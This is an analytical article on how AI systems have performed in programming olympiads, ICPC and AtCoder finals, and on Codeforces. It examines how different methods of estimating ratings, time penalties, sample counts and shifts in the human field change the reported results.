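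Ficek and colleagues also suggest why their reinforcement learning had so little effect. The model received a reward only for full marks, so it learned nothing from a problem unless some of its 16 attempts succeeded and others failed. After the imitation stage, fewer problems may have produced such mixed results. Applying reinforcement learning to the original model, without the imitation stage, raised the score by only about 19 points.

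The remaining 177 points came from the cycle of sampling, selection and feedback. The system chooses the ten programs for each round so that they differ as much as possible. In the next round, it gives the model several earlier programs with their scores and the best score so far on every subtask, and the model chooses one unsolved subtask to work on.

Suppose the invented problem about the largest sum gives 30 points for lists of up to 1,000 numbers and 70 for longer ones. In the first round, a slow but correct program earns the 30 points. A fast program fails both subtasks because its running maximum starts at zero. The next prompt contains both programs and shows that the other 70 points have not been earned. The model can keep the fast method and find its mistake by comparing it with the slow program, which it could not do if it started from scratch.

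The contest rules allow this use of feedback, but they prohibit as cheating the use of the feedback system to extract hidden test data and submit a program fitted to those tests (IOI, 2026). NVIDIA's prompts contain only subtask scores, which every student can also see.

The four later rounds added 108 points, but they also used 800 more samples per problem, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from feedback alone. Nano-CC used at most 6,000 samples across five rounds and six problems, about a thirtieth of what GenCluster used, and scored 21 points more.

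The larger model, Ultra-CC, benefited more from the later rounds. It was 17 points behind Nano-CC after the first round and 34 points ahead after the fifth. It reached the gold threshold after three rounds, while Nano-CC needed four.

### Above every human in 2026

NVIDIA then prepared a version of Ultra-CC for the 2026 olympiad, held in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, from 9 to 16 August. The system worked on the problems during the contest, before they were public, with the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access. Ficek and colleagues report that it scored 535.4. The best human scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12. To the team's knowledge, no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on any olympiad problem set.

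The team had changed several things for the event, using the 2025 problems as a practice set. They trained Ultra-CC on solutions from GLM-5.2, which were shorter and better than those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also stored the model's weights at lower precision, which reduced its single-sample score on the 2025 problems from about 356 to 317 but made it 3.7 times as fast. Because time was fixed, the extra samples this allowed more than made up for their lower quality.

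In the last of the five rounds, the system drew 1,000 samples per problem instead of 200. It ran them on generated test inputs and picked the final ten submissions with a scoring script that the model had written. In total it could draw up to 10,800 samples. If they were as long as the samples for the 2025 problems, that many would come to about 900 million tokens, roughly a sixteenth of GenCluster's total.

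The run used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips, while each student had one workstation. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison equalizes time and number of submissions, but not resources. NVIDIA was not an official contestant, and the olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, so the claim that nobody intervened rests, again, on the developer's account.

Repeat runs are good evidence that the score was not a fluke. After the contest, the team ran the standard version of its method five more times on the 2026 problems and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with a mean of 521.72. At least one of these runs would have finished just behind the top human. The live score was within this range and only 14 points above the mean, though the special preparations for the final round may have helped a little.

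NVIDIA's appears to be the only published live AI result from 2026. In February, the olympiad's president, Sun Teck Tan, intended to hold a more formal AI contest that summer. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) record that the International Committee had not yet agreed to this and that it formed a working group. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* named the 2026 olympiad as OpenAI's probable next target, but no OpenAI score has appeared.

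In 2025, the olympiad's scientific committee said it strongly preferred companies to bring their hardware to the contest, where staff could enforce the limits. That would be practical for a small system but could be hard to arrange for one with 760 GPUs.

### Three years side by side

The rules barely changed between 2024 and 2026, but the difficulty of the problems changed much more. Dividing each score by that year's gold threshold partly corrects for the changes in difficulty. The last column gives the highest possible value of this ratio.

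| Year | Live AI entry | Score | Gold threshold | Score ÷ threshold | Perfect score ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI, o1-ioi | 213 | 359.71 | 0.59 | 1.67 |
| 2025 | OpenAI, general-purpose models | 533.29 | 438.30 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| 2026 | NVIDIA, Ultra-CC | 535.4 | 361.12 | 1.48 | 1.66 |

OpenAI went from just below bronze in 2024 to sixth place in 2025, and it replaced a model specialised for the olympiad with general ones. o3's later run on the 2024 problems falls between the two results, at 1.10 times the gold threshold. Greater computation could explain part of the improvement, but this is hard to check because OpenAI disclosed the number of samples only for 2024.

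The further rise to 1.48 in 2026 is much weaker evidence of progress. With Ultra-CC, the standard version of NVIDIA's method averaged 502 points on the 2025 problems (1.15 times the threshold) and 522 on the 2026 problems (1.44 times). The training data may have differed between these tests, but the ratio rose mostly because the 2026 problems, though apparently no harder for the system, were much harder for the students, which lowered the threshold.

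NVIDIA's standard system also scored 31 points less on the 2025 problems than OpenAI's entry had scored live that year. The two live AI scores, 533 and 535, are almost identical, while the top human score fell from 591 to 498. Whether an AI system finished ahead of every human therefore depended heavily on how hard the students found that year's problems. The 2026 result is still impressive for a model whose developers plan to release the weights, but it probably doesn't show how far the strongest systems had advanced since 2025.

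In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark updated in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on eighteen problems from three olympiads, including all six from 2026. Both models had finished training before the 2026 problems came out. Each submitted one program per problem and saw no scores beforehand. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 24 minutes and $5.31 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 32 minutes and $6.50.

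Noam Brown's expectation was about right. A little over a year after the 2025 contest, the best models no longer needed an outside procedure to choose among thousands of samples. Because their scores were perfect, the olympiad can no longer measure how much better the next models are.

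## Ratings above 3000 and first places in the ICPC and AtCoder finals

Codeforces ratings have no maximum, so in principle they can still distinguish between systems that get full marks at the olympiad. In February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, the specialised reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports a Codeforces rating of 3455, which is 731 points above o3's 2724. That gap means odds of about 67 to one that Deep Think would place higher than o3 in a contest. Only seven people had a higher rating than Deep Think in a list of top users that Codeforces displayed in 2026.

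### How Google arrived at 3455

Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the method in two sentences. The company took the problems from all Codeforces contests from April to October 2025 and kept the 222 rated above 1500 by clist.by, an independent site that lists programming contests and calculates its own problem ratings. Deep Think had one attempt at each problem.

Google did not publish the number of problems solved, how it accounted for time, or the formula that turned these attempts into a rating. Time alone can change a contest score a great deal, as o3's result in Good Bye 2023 showed.

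The choice of problems suggests that Google did not simply simulate whole contests. A contest score includes the easy problems, so Google must either have assumed that Deep Think solved them or estimated the rating from the harder ones alone. In the second case, leaving out the easy problems makes little difference, because by the Codeforces formula a contestant rated 3455 fails on a 1500-rated problem about once in 77,000 attempts. The same contestant solves 93% of problems rated 3000 and 44% of those rated 3500, so an estimate based on solve rates would depend mostly on the few hardest problems. If 20 of the 222 problems were rated 3500 and the others added no information, luck alone would typically move the estimate by about 80 points in either direction.

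A single attempt by Deep Think may also use far more computation than a single answer from a chat model. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, list parallel thinking among the techniques behind an earlier version, so one attempt may include several lines of reasoning. Google did not report how much computation was used. It also did not report checking the training data for the test problems, whose solutions had been online for at least three months when it announced the result.

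For comparison, Google ran rival models on the same problems through their public interfaces. It left out one of the strongest, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, because the connection kept timing out.

### Agent systems in simulated and live rounds

Other ratings above 3000 come from agent systems, which make an existing model plan, test and revise its work. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one with four agents that use the same language model. A Planner restates the problem and picks an approach, and a Solver writes the program. An Oracle builds tests whose answers it can confirm, and a Hacker looks for inputs that break the program. For the invented problem about the largest sum, the Hacker might try a list of only negative numbers, or one with 200,000 entries. Each agent also has a store of past experience and learns which entries are useful, while the language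 model stays unchanged.

The team simulated 12 Codeforces rounds with 76 problems in total, inserted Solvita into each round's standings and calculated the rating that matched its place. With GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro as the language model, Solvita ended at 3000 or higher. The same models without Solvita's agents ended between 2700 and 2850.

There is good reason to doubt these figures, because the models may well have seen the solutions. The Solvita paper describes the rounds, numbered 952 to 963, as later than the models' training data. But a contestant's Codeforces record dates Round 947 to May 2024, so the simulated rounds probably took place soon after that, long before any of the three models was released.

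Some of the rounds were also in Division 2, where everyone who competes for a rating is below 2100. Suppose the strongest opponents in such a round are a hundred people rated just under 2100. Second place then corresponds to a performance rating of about 2900 and third place to about 2780. A rating above 3000 requires first places, and its exact value depends on how the calculation treats them.

Another of the team's results is hard to reconcile with the ratings. Without the agents, GPT-5.4 solved only 40% of 165 problems from CodeContests with one attempt each. AlphaCode, whose estimated rating was 1238, had solved 34% of the validation problems in the same collection with a million samples per problem. A system whose true rating is 2700 should do much better than 40%. In its own test, o3 solved every problem rated below 2000. Solvita raised GPT-5.4's score from 40% to 82%, so the agents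 clearly help, and this gain is better evidence of that than the rating is.

GrandCode, another agent system, competed live and finished first in Round 1087 on 21 March 2026, Round 1088 on 28 March and Round 1089 on 29 March, ahead of several Legendary Grandmasters. Codeforces users had been asking for live tests since AlphaCode 2. The Round 1087 win counts for less than the other two because, according to another contestant's record on Codeforces, it was a Division 2 round, which the strongest humans can enter only for practice.

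### Why first places give no rating

GrandCode's three wins cannot be converted into a rating by the method that *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* used for o3, which looks for the rating $R$ that makes the observed places most likely. If a system finishes first in every contest, it has beaten every opponent $j$, and the log-likelihood from the o3 calculation reduces to

$$\ell(R)=-\sum_c\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_j\log\left(1+10^{(R_j-R)/400}\right).$$

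Raising $R$ brings every term closer to zero, so a higher rating always fits the results better and the likelihood has no peak. The results can support a statement such as "probably above 3800" but not a best estimate.

The problem begins before a system wins everything, because there are so few strong opponents. The list that put seven people above 3455 has only six above 3500. Its top ten ranges from Benjamin Qi (Benq) at 3792 to Um_nik at 3376. The next table gives the expected rank of a newcomer competing against all ten.

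| Newcomer's rating | Expected rank |
|---|---|
| 3455 | 6.95 |
| 3800 | 2.99 |
| 4000 | 1.78 |
| 4400 | 1.09 |
| 4800 | 1.01 |

A few rounds would be enough to tell a system rated 3455 from one rated 3800. But a system rated 4400 would lose to one of the ten only about once in eleven rounds, and one rated 4800 only about once in 110. Telling these two apart would take dozens of rounds with all of the best humans present, and many rounds attract only some of them.

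A single loss makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on that loss. The best-fitting rating is about 4380 with nine first places and one second place against these ten people, and about 4255 with eight first places and two second places.

An account that competes in live rounds always has a finite rating, because Codeforces changes ratings gradually. This does not solve the problem either. Suppose an account is so strong that its expected rank is $1+s$, where $s$ is small, and it wins. The geometric mean of its expected and actual ranks is

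$$\sqrt{(1+s)\cdot 1}\approx 1+\frac{s}{2}.$$

Near the top, an account's rating must rise by $400\log_{10}2\approx 120$ points to halve $s$. After a win, Codeforces raises the rating by half that amount, about 60 points, apart from the site's small corrections. Each further win adds about another 60, without limit, so the rating of an account that always wins mostly reflects how many rounds it has entered.

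Human ratings near the top also fluctuate too much for precise comparisons, and the same rating can mean a different rank among humans from one month to the next. In two copies of the Codeforces list from 2026, the user maroonrk has ratings of 3521 and 3361. Korotkevich is at 3428 in one copy, below Deep Think's 3455, and at 3470 in the other, above it. He had passed 4000 in 2024, and his rating may have fallen since then because he had some bad rounds or because the competition became stronger, possibly with help from AI.

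### A problem that one person solved

Problem ratings have a similar limit. Codeforces caps them at 3500, so a problem that one excellent contestant solved can have the same rating as a problem that nobody could have solved in a week. Human results then give little indication of which is harder for an AI system.

NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a small test that used a problem of this kind. The problem came from a Division 1 round on 21 November 2026, and five days later journalists gave it to three commercial models without internet access. In the problem, two players each have pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player may pass or use a piece to strike an opposing one, which removes the smaller of the two, or both if they are equal. The program must work out who wins if both sides play perfectly.

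Only one of the 519 contestants solved this problem: Kevin114514, the winner of the round, almost 110 minutes into the contest. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5. Both found the same rule, which first compares the players' largest pieces and then how many each player has of that size. Their programs gave the same answers as a slow brute-force solution on 10,000 small cases, and the same answers as each other on six large ones. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no access to tools in that run, returned a command to test its conjecture instead of a solution.

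The journalists never submitted the programs to the Codeforces judge, so they could have missed a rare error or a slow case. The time comparison also favors the models, since each worked on one problem while the humans had seven to solve in two hours. Even so, two models probably solved in a quarter of an hour a problem that only one contestant solved in the whole round. All three models took less than ten minutes to write programs that passed the journalists' tests for an easier problem from the same round, which 58 people had solved.

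### Twelve out of twelve at the 2025 World Finals

Contests between AI systems and the best humans don't require estimating a rating, but they show only who finished ahead. At the ICPC World Finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took part with AI systems. The table combines their results with the top human standings from CPHOF, an archive of programming contest results.

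| Entry | Problems solved | Penalty time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | – |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1,478 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 677 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 1,116 |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 1,425 |
| Tsinghua University | 9 | 865 |

OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model, neither trained specifically for the contest. Both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. According to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison (2025), GPT-5 solved 11 problems, each on the first submission, and the experimental model solved the last one on the ninth submission. The eight failed submissions would have added 160 minutes to a human team's penalty time, but a team that solved all 12 problems would have won regardless of penalty.

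The system received the same PDF of problems and the same five hours as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. It sent its programs to an official ICPC judge, which tested them in parallel with the human entries. It could compile and run code but had no internet access. Rohaninejad also said OpenAI had built no special procedure around the models for the event. At the olympiad a few weeks earlier, the company had used a simple heuristic to help choose submissions.

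GPT-5, which was already a commercial product, solved as many problems as the winning team. But another model chose which of its programs to submit, and OpenAI did not disclose how many programs GPT-5 had written for each problem.

Google DeepMind's system competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Several Gemini agents proposed programs, ran them in terminals and revised them using all the attempts so far. The system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Lin and Cheng calculate that its 10 problems and 677 minutes would have put it second among the university teams. The late start doesn't affect this ranking, because adding ten minutes to each of the 10 problems would bring the total to 777, still well below Tokyo's 1,116.

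No human team solved Problem C, which was one of the problems Gemini solved. The task was to set a network of ducts, each of which can be open, closed or partly open, so that liquid fills all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value so that dynamic programming, a standard method, could find the best setting for any fixed priorities. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, then turns the original problem into a search for the priorities that constrain the flow most. The quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped, so the program could find its lowest point by repeatedly discarding parts of the range that could not contain it.

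Gemini found this solution within half an hour, but it failed on two problems that the St. Petersburg team solved. That team missed only Problem C. As with o3, the order of difficulty for the AI system differed from the order for humans.

VentureBeat reported that the ICPC organisers supervised the AI entries under contest rules, but the systems did not formally compete alongside the teams. For Google DeepMind's entry, the organisers confirmed that the submitted programs were complete and correct but did not check the system or the process that produced them. This evidence is somewhat stronger than that from the 2025 olympiad, where online entries relied on an honour system, but outsiders still depend on the companies' accounts of how their systems worked.

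The AI systems had the same amount of time as the student teams, but not the same hardware. Only one student in a team can type at a time, and the team has to decide which problem to do first, while an AI system can work on all 12 at once. Neither company disclosed how much computation it used. More parallel work can explain much of Gemini's low penalty time, but it explains less well how Gemini solved Problem C, which none of the 139 teams solved.

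No AI system has yet had the chance to repeat these results at the next World Finals. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* announced the 2026 finals for 15 to 20 November. ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026), a July draft, kept those dates and listed no event for AI systems. The contest's official site now gives 4 to 9 April 2027.

### The AtCoder finals

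The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring some of the world's best contestants to Japan each year and have two divisions. In the algorithm division, a program has to solve each problem exactly, as on Codeforces. In the heuristic division, problems have no practical exact solution, so contestants compete to find the best approximate one. For example, they might plan routes for a hundred delivery vans and earn more points for a shorter total distance.

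OpenAI first entered the heuristic division of the AtCoder finals in 2025. Its model worked for ten hours without human help, under the same conditions as the finalists, and came second. It led early on, but Psyho, an experienced contestant, overtook it. An AI system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI later won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. The company put the cost of computation at $1,300, one of the few published figures for a live contest. That contest had more entrants than the finals but was open to everyone, so the win is not directly comparable with OpenAI's second place.

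In July 2026, an OpenAI system finished first in the algorithm division, solving all five problems and scoring 8,300 points. The best human, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300, and no human solved problems C or E. The contest was an exhibition match, and OpenAI sponsored the event. Anyone who won the contest and beat the AI system would have received a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen.

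The Decoder followed the contest through Psyho's posts, which show that the win was harder than the score suggests. The system solved the first three problems quickly, but after two hours it had failed several times to solve D and E. At that point no human had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours and E later. AtCoder's finals problems typically require a lot of thought and relatively little code, and Psyho considered D and E unusually hard even for an AtCoder final.

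Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system during the livestream as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness, a program that lets the model use more computation during the contest. The system had no internet access. OpenAI did not say how much computation the harness used, so the result doesn't show what the model could do in one attempt.

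Minaiev had expected the system to solve everything, but not to struggle as it did. It had usually finished earlier contests within an hour, and the team had never seen AtCoder problems as hard as D and E. He also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. That is an employee's estimate, but it suggests that very hard problems could still distinguish successive models after both had passed the range of human ratings.

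## How the estimation method changes the rating

The exhibition wins show which systems can beat the best humans, but the ratings from 1238 to 3455 are all estimates, calculated in different ways. Two research benchmarks use other methods. Quan, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba published CodeElo in January 2025, and Zheng, Cheng and colleagues introduced *LiveCodeBench Pro* later that year. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, olympiad medallists sorted the problems and examined the models' mistakes. The table compares both benchmarks' methods with those used to rate AlphaCode, o3 and Gemini 3 Deep Think.

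| | AlphaCode | OpenAI (o3) | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro | Google (Deep Think) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | Ten, December 2021 | Twelve, December 2023 to August 2024 | About six months of rounds in 2024 | Codeforces problems from a set of 584 | 222 problems, April to October 2025 |
| Attempts per problem | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Time | Simulated from the speed of 7,500 chips | Median human times | No penalty | Left out | Not disclosed |
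| Samples and tools | Up to a million samples, filtered on the example tests | 1,162 samples, with code execution | Eight samples, no tools | One sample, no tools | One attempt, perhaps with parallel reasoning |
| Judge | Codeforces | OpenAI, with the full tests | Codeforces | Official contest tests | Not disclosed |
| Formula | Successive updates of one account | One rating fitted to all the places | One rating per contest, then the average | Bayesian fit to problem ratings | Not disclosed |

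Few pairs of columns match in more than one row. Some of these choices have little effect on the rating, but others change it by several hundred points, about as much as the difference between successive models.

### CodeElo

Researchers cannot download all the hidden tests that Codeforces uses, and homemade tests often accept wrong programs. CodeElo therefore submits each program to Codeforces and uses the site's verdict. A model gets eight attempts per problem, and every sample counts as a submission, so the model needs no strategy for choosing which samples to submit.

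CodeElo applies no time penalty, so it scores every solution as if it were submitted at the start of the contest. It calculates a performance rating from the model's place in each contest, then averages these ratings.

This method gives OpenAI's o1-mini a rating of 1578, compared with the 1650 that OpenAI reported. The two figures are close, but this may be partly luck, since leaving out the time penalty raises the model's rating and allowing eight attempts instead of OpenAI's usual ten lowers it a little.

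Averaging gives every contest the same weight, including those where a single problem decided the result. Horace He's estimate for AlphaCode 2 had the same weakness, but CodeElo covers many more contests, so one unusual result affects its average less.

Using the official judge also makes a large evaluation hard for outsiders to repeat, because Codeforces limits automatic submissions. LiveOIBench (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by judging programs offline. Its 403 olympiad problems have an average of 60 expert-designed test cases each, but no comparable supply exists for ordinary Codeforces rounds.

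### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro uses only the problem ratings, not the standings. It treats each problem as an opponent and uses the Codeforces formula for the chance $\pi_i(r)$ that a model rated $r$ solves problem $i$.

Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model solved the problem and 0 if it did not. The benchmark chooses the rating that maximises

$$\sum_i\Bigl[y_i\ln\pi_i(r)+(1-y_i)\ln\bigl(1-\pi_i(r)\bigr)\Bigr]-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

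The sum measures how well a rating explains the successes and failures. The last term is the Bayesian prior that ratings are spread around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. It pulls the estimate towards $\mu$, most strongly when there are few problems.

A rating estimate has to account for problem difficulty, as results by topic show. OpenAI's o4-mini-high (o4-mini at its high reasoning setting) solved 75% of the problems that use two pointers, a simple technique for scanning a list, but only 37% of those that use segment trees, a more complex data structure. Its rating was still higher for segment trees (2495) than for two pointers (1923), because the segment tree problems were harder, with an average rating of 2629 compared with 1777 for the two pointers problems.

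This method does not directly account for speed. LiveCodeBench Pro estimates that calculations assuming unlimited typing speed inflate models' ratings by 200 to 300 points. Time still has some effect, because the problem ratings come from timed contests.

In 2025, o4-mini-high led the benchmark with a rating of 2116, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1992. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini. The benchmark gave each model one attempt and no tools. o4-mini-high solved 83.1% of the easy problems (rated up to 2000), 53.5% of the medium ones (up to 3000) and none of the hard ones.

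The zero on hard problems has little effect on the rating, although it drew a lot of attention as evidence of a gap between models and the best humans. By the formula, a human rated 2116 would solve a problem rated 3100 only about once in 290 attempts. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/71, so each tier probably had 71 problems, and a human with that rating would most likely have solved no hard ones either.

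The finding is now mainly of historical interest. o3 had already solved a few such problems by choosing among many samples, and two newer models probably solved one in a single attempt in November 2026.

The benchmark's team also investigated why its rating for o4-mini was so much lower than OpenAI's 2719. At the medium reasoning setting, the model's rating rose 541 points, from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. The team attributed the remaining 385-point gap mainly to tools. It stopped after three attempts at the high setting because each pass through the problems cost about $200.

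Tools probably explain only part of the difference, since they added 159 and 286 points to the ratings of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The higher reasoning setting, the choice of contests and the treatment of time could account for the rest.

### One set of solutions, several ratings

A small example shows how much the formulas' results can differ. Suppose a two-hour contest has five problems, rated 1000, 1400, 1800, 2200 and 2600, with starting values of 500, 1000, 1500, 2000 and 2500 points. A model solves the first three, each on the first attempt. Its opponents are again five people rated 2400, 2100, 1800, 1500 and 1200. The strongest scores 4,110 points, the next 2,690, and the others less than 2,000.

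With no time penalty, the model receives all 3,000 points and finishes second. If it is instead assigned the median human times, say 10, 30 and 70 minutes, it loses 20, 120 and 420 points, scores 2,440 and finishes third. Estimating the rating from the problem ratings ignores the opponents. Without the prior, this method gives the rating at which a contestant should solve three of these five problems on average.

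| Method | Score | Place | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing place, no time penalty | 3,000 | 2nd | 2280 |
| Finishing place, median human times | 2,440 | 3rd | 1950 |
| Fit to problem ratings | – | – | 2000 |

The 330-point difference between the first two rows comes only from how time is treated. It is this large because the field of contestants is tiny, but it is not far from the 200 to 300 points that the LiveCodeBench Pro team estimates.

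The formulas also disagree about which problems matter. Suppose the model fails the problem rated 1800 but solves the one rated 2200, for which the median time is 80 minutes. Its score with median times rises to 2,720 points, enough for second place and a rating of 2280. The fit to problem ratings stays at 2000, as the condition for its maximum shows. If the model solved $s$ problems, then at the best-fitting rating

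$$\frac{\ln 10}{400}\Bigl(s-\sum_i\pi_i(r)\Bigr)=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a given set of attempted problems, this equation depends only on how many the model solved, not on which ones. This loses information about models with irregular abilities, such as o3. The LiveCodeBench Pro paper argues that, at the same pass rate, its method gives more credit for solving hard problems than for solving easy ones, but that is true only if the models being compared attempted different problems.

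The prior can also matter. With only five problems, the estimated rating has a standard error of about 270 points. A prior with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 500 would lower the estimate in the example from 2000 to about 1890. With a few hundred problems, the prior would usually have little effect.

A model that solves every problem is an exception, because without a prior its rating would be infinite, for the same reason that a series of first places gives no rating. With the prior above, a model that solved all five problems would get about 2540, but another reasonable prior could change this figure by hundreds of points. The prior lets LiveCodeBench Pro always report a rating, even when the problems have become too easy to measure a model's ability.

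### Order, division and luck

The largest direct test of these effects is *When Elo Lies*, which appeared in February 2026. It drew on 79 Codeforces contests held between February and September 2025 and kept the 37 in which every problem could be checked, 260 problems in total. It tested five reasoning models: DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each experiment used eight of the contests, two from each division.

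One experiment changed only the order of submissions. A model wrote three, six or nine programs per problem, and the researchers submitted a correct one either first or after all the incorrect ones. Another experiment compared ratings between divisions, and a third repeated the same test three times. The table gives the largest effect in each experiment.

| What changed | Largest shift in rating | Where it occurred |
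|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 | Qwen3 235B in a Division 2 round |
| Division | 1,122 | DeepSeek V3.1, 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4 |
| Repeated run | 349 | MiniMax-M2, mean over eight contests |

These are the maximum shifts, and typical ones were smaller. For DeepSeek V3.1, submission order changed the rating by an average of 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 points with nine, because more failures could come before the correct program. Repeated runs differed by 215 points for DeepSeek V3.1 but only 29 for Kimi K2.

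The shift of 1,122 points is probably due more to the small number of contests than to the divisions themselves. DeepSeek V3.1 did much better in Division 2 than in Division 1, where its two ratings were 1098 and 909. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2054 in Division 1, with a standard deviation of 1,352. For two contests, that implies ratings of about 1100 and 3010, both far from the average.

Such jumps happen because a weak model may solve only one problem in a Division 1 round, or none. In one round, DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points. That one problem changes an average over eight contests by about 170 points.

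This sensitivity makes test quality especially important. The study used 13,691 tests, about 53 per problem. A language model wrote most of them, and the official solutions supplied the correct outputs. For problems with several valid answers, another model wrote the program that checked them. The study acknowledges that some wrong solutions may have passed. Accepting one wrong solution to a hard problem could raise a contest rating by more than 1,000 points.

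The paper also has two smaller problems. Its division counts add up to 35 contests instead of 37. Its printed formula, which follows CodeElo, sets a model's place equal to the expected number of opponents ahead of it, when it should add one. In the example above, this would give second place a rating of 1950 instead of 2280 and first place a finite rating. In a field of thousands, the omission matters only near the top.

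*When Elo Lies* argues convincingly that a rating from a few contests and a single run can be badly wrong, but its largest figures should not serve as general error margins. OpenAI tested o3 on twelve contests, fitted one rating to all of them and used strong tests, which removes much of the instability the study found.

Even so, a model's rating calculated from problem ratings varies with the type of contest. LiveCodeBench Pro rates o4-mini-high at 2174 in Division 2 rounds, 2040 in Division 1 and 1840 in combined rounds. Ten models averaged 1456 in Division 3 and 1111 in combined rounds. LiveCodeBench Pro also reports that models do best on problems that need standard techniques or step-by-step derivations, which are common in the lower divisions, and worse on those that depend on an unusual observation.

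Leaving out problems that are hard to test can raise a rating for a similar reason. On interactive problems, o4-mini-high performed at only about 1500. OpenAI excluded a contest from o3's test because it contained an interactive problem, and *When Elo Lies* dropped 111 problems whose answers could not be checked reliably. Interactive problems made up only about 4% of the LiveCodeBench Pro set, so excluding them probably has a small effect on an overall rating.

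### DeepSeek-R1 at 2029 and 1530

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with open weights, has two official ratings that differ by 499 points. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 2029, slightly below the 2061 it quotes for OpenAI's o1. *When Elo Lies* cites a later DeepSeek report with a rating of 1530 and calls the change a downward revision for the same version of the model.

The labels in the two reports suggest that the ratings of 2029 and 1530 come from different classes of contest, and that DeepSeek did not withdraw the earlier one. The 2029 comes from ten Division 2 contests, for which experts had written tests. The 1530 is in the table that DeepSeek published with its May 2025 update, R1-0528, in a row labelled "Codeforces-Div1". NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 0528* reproduces that row.

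The discrepancy still shows that comparing ratings from different tests can be misleading. The updated model's rating on the Division 1 test was 1930, about 100 points below the original 2029, which would suggest that the update had made the model worse. On the same test, the update had improved its rating by 400 points.

The division may not explain the whole difference. In LiveCodeBench Pro, the original R1 has a rating of 1191 in Division 2 and 1319 in Division 1, so it did slightly better in the harder division. Its Division 2 rating is also 838 points below DeepSeek's figure for that division. DeepSeek drew 16 samples per problem to estimate the model's success rate but did not explain how it turned the results into a rating, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of the formula, the attempts and the choice of contests.

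### One rating, several percentiles

Developers often add a percentile to make a rating easier to understand, but the percentile depends on which humans they count, as it did with AlphaCode. OpenAI put GPT-4o's rating of 808 in the 11th percentile, but in CodeElo's table the same rating is at about the 31st. The next table compares ratings near 800, 1800 and 2100, with the percentile after each rating.

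| Source | Near 800 | Near 1800 | Near 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 808: 11 | 1807: 93 | 2092: 96 |
| DeepSeek | 759: 23.6 | 1820: 93.4 | 2029: 96.3 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 804: 29.3 | 1777: 95.1 | 2116: 98.5 |
| CodeElo | 808: about 31 | – | – |

The sources' percentiles differ by 20 percentage points near a rating of 800 but by only a few at higher ratings. New accounts could explain this, since Codeforces displays artificially low ratings for them. Suppose 11 of 100 established contestants are rated below 808. If a developer also counts 29 newcomers, all with displayed ratings below 808, then 40 of 129 people, or 31%, are below that rating. At a rating of 1807, the same newcomers raise the percentile only from 93 to about 95.

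The sources do not define their populations in enough detail to show whether newcomers are the actual cause. But the example shows why a rise in percentile can be misleading. OpenAI's percentile rose from 11 for GPT-4o to 89 for o1, a gain of 78 points. If the lower figure had been 31, the gain would have been 58 points, with no change in either model. Near the top, percentiles can instead understate improvement, because they barely change while the rating increases by hundreds of points.

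### Changes in the human field

All these methods measure AI systems against human results, and AI has been changing how people practise and compete. Weaker contestants who use AI during a round finish ahead of people they would normally lose to. An AI system that once finished behind 20 contestants might now finish behind 40, even though its programs are just as good. If the 20 additional contestants have low ratings, the formula assigns them a low probability of finishing ahead of the system, and the system's performance rating falls by at least 120 points.

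This effect changes as the ratings adjust. Contestants who regularly use AI gain points at the expense of others, so an honest contestant's rating may fall even if their skill stays the same. A problem's rating also falls if more people solve it with AI help. A model tested in a year when ratings have fallen this way gets a lower rating for the same skill.

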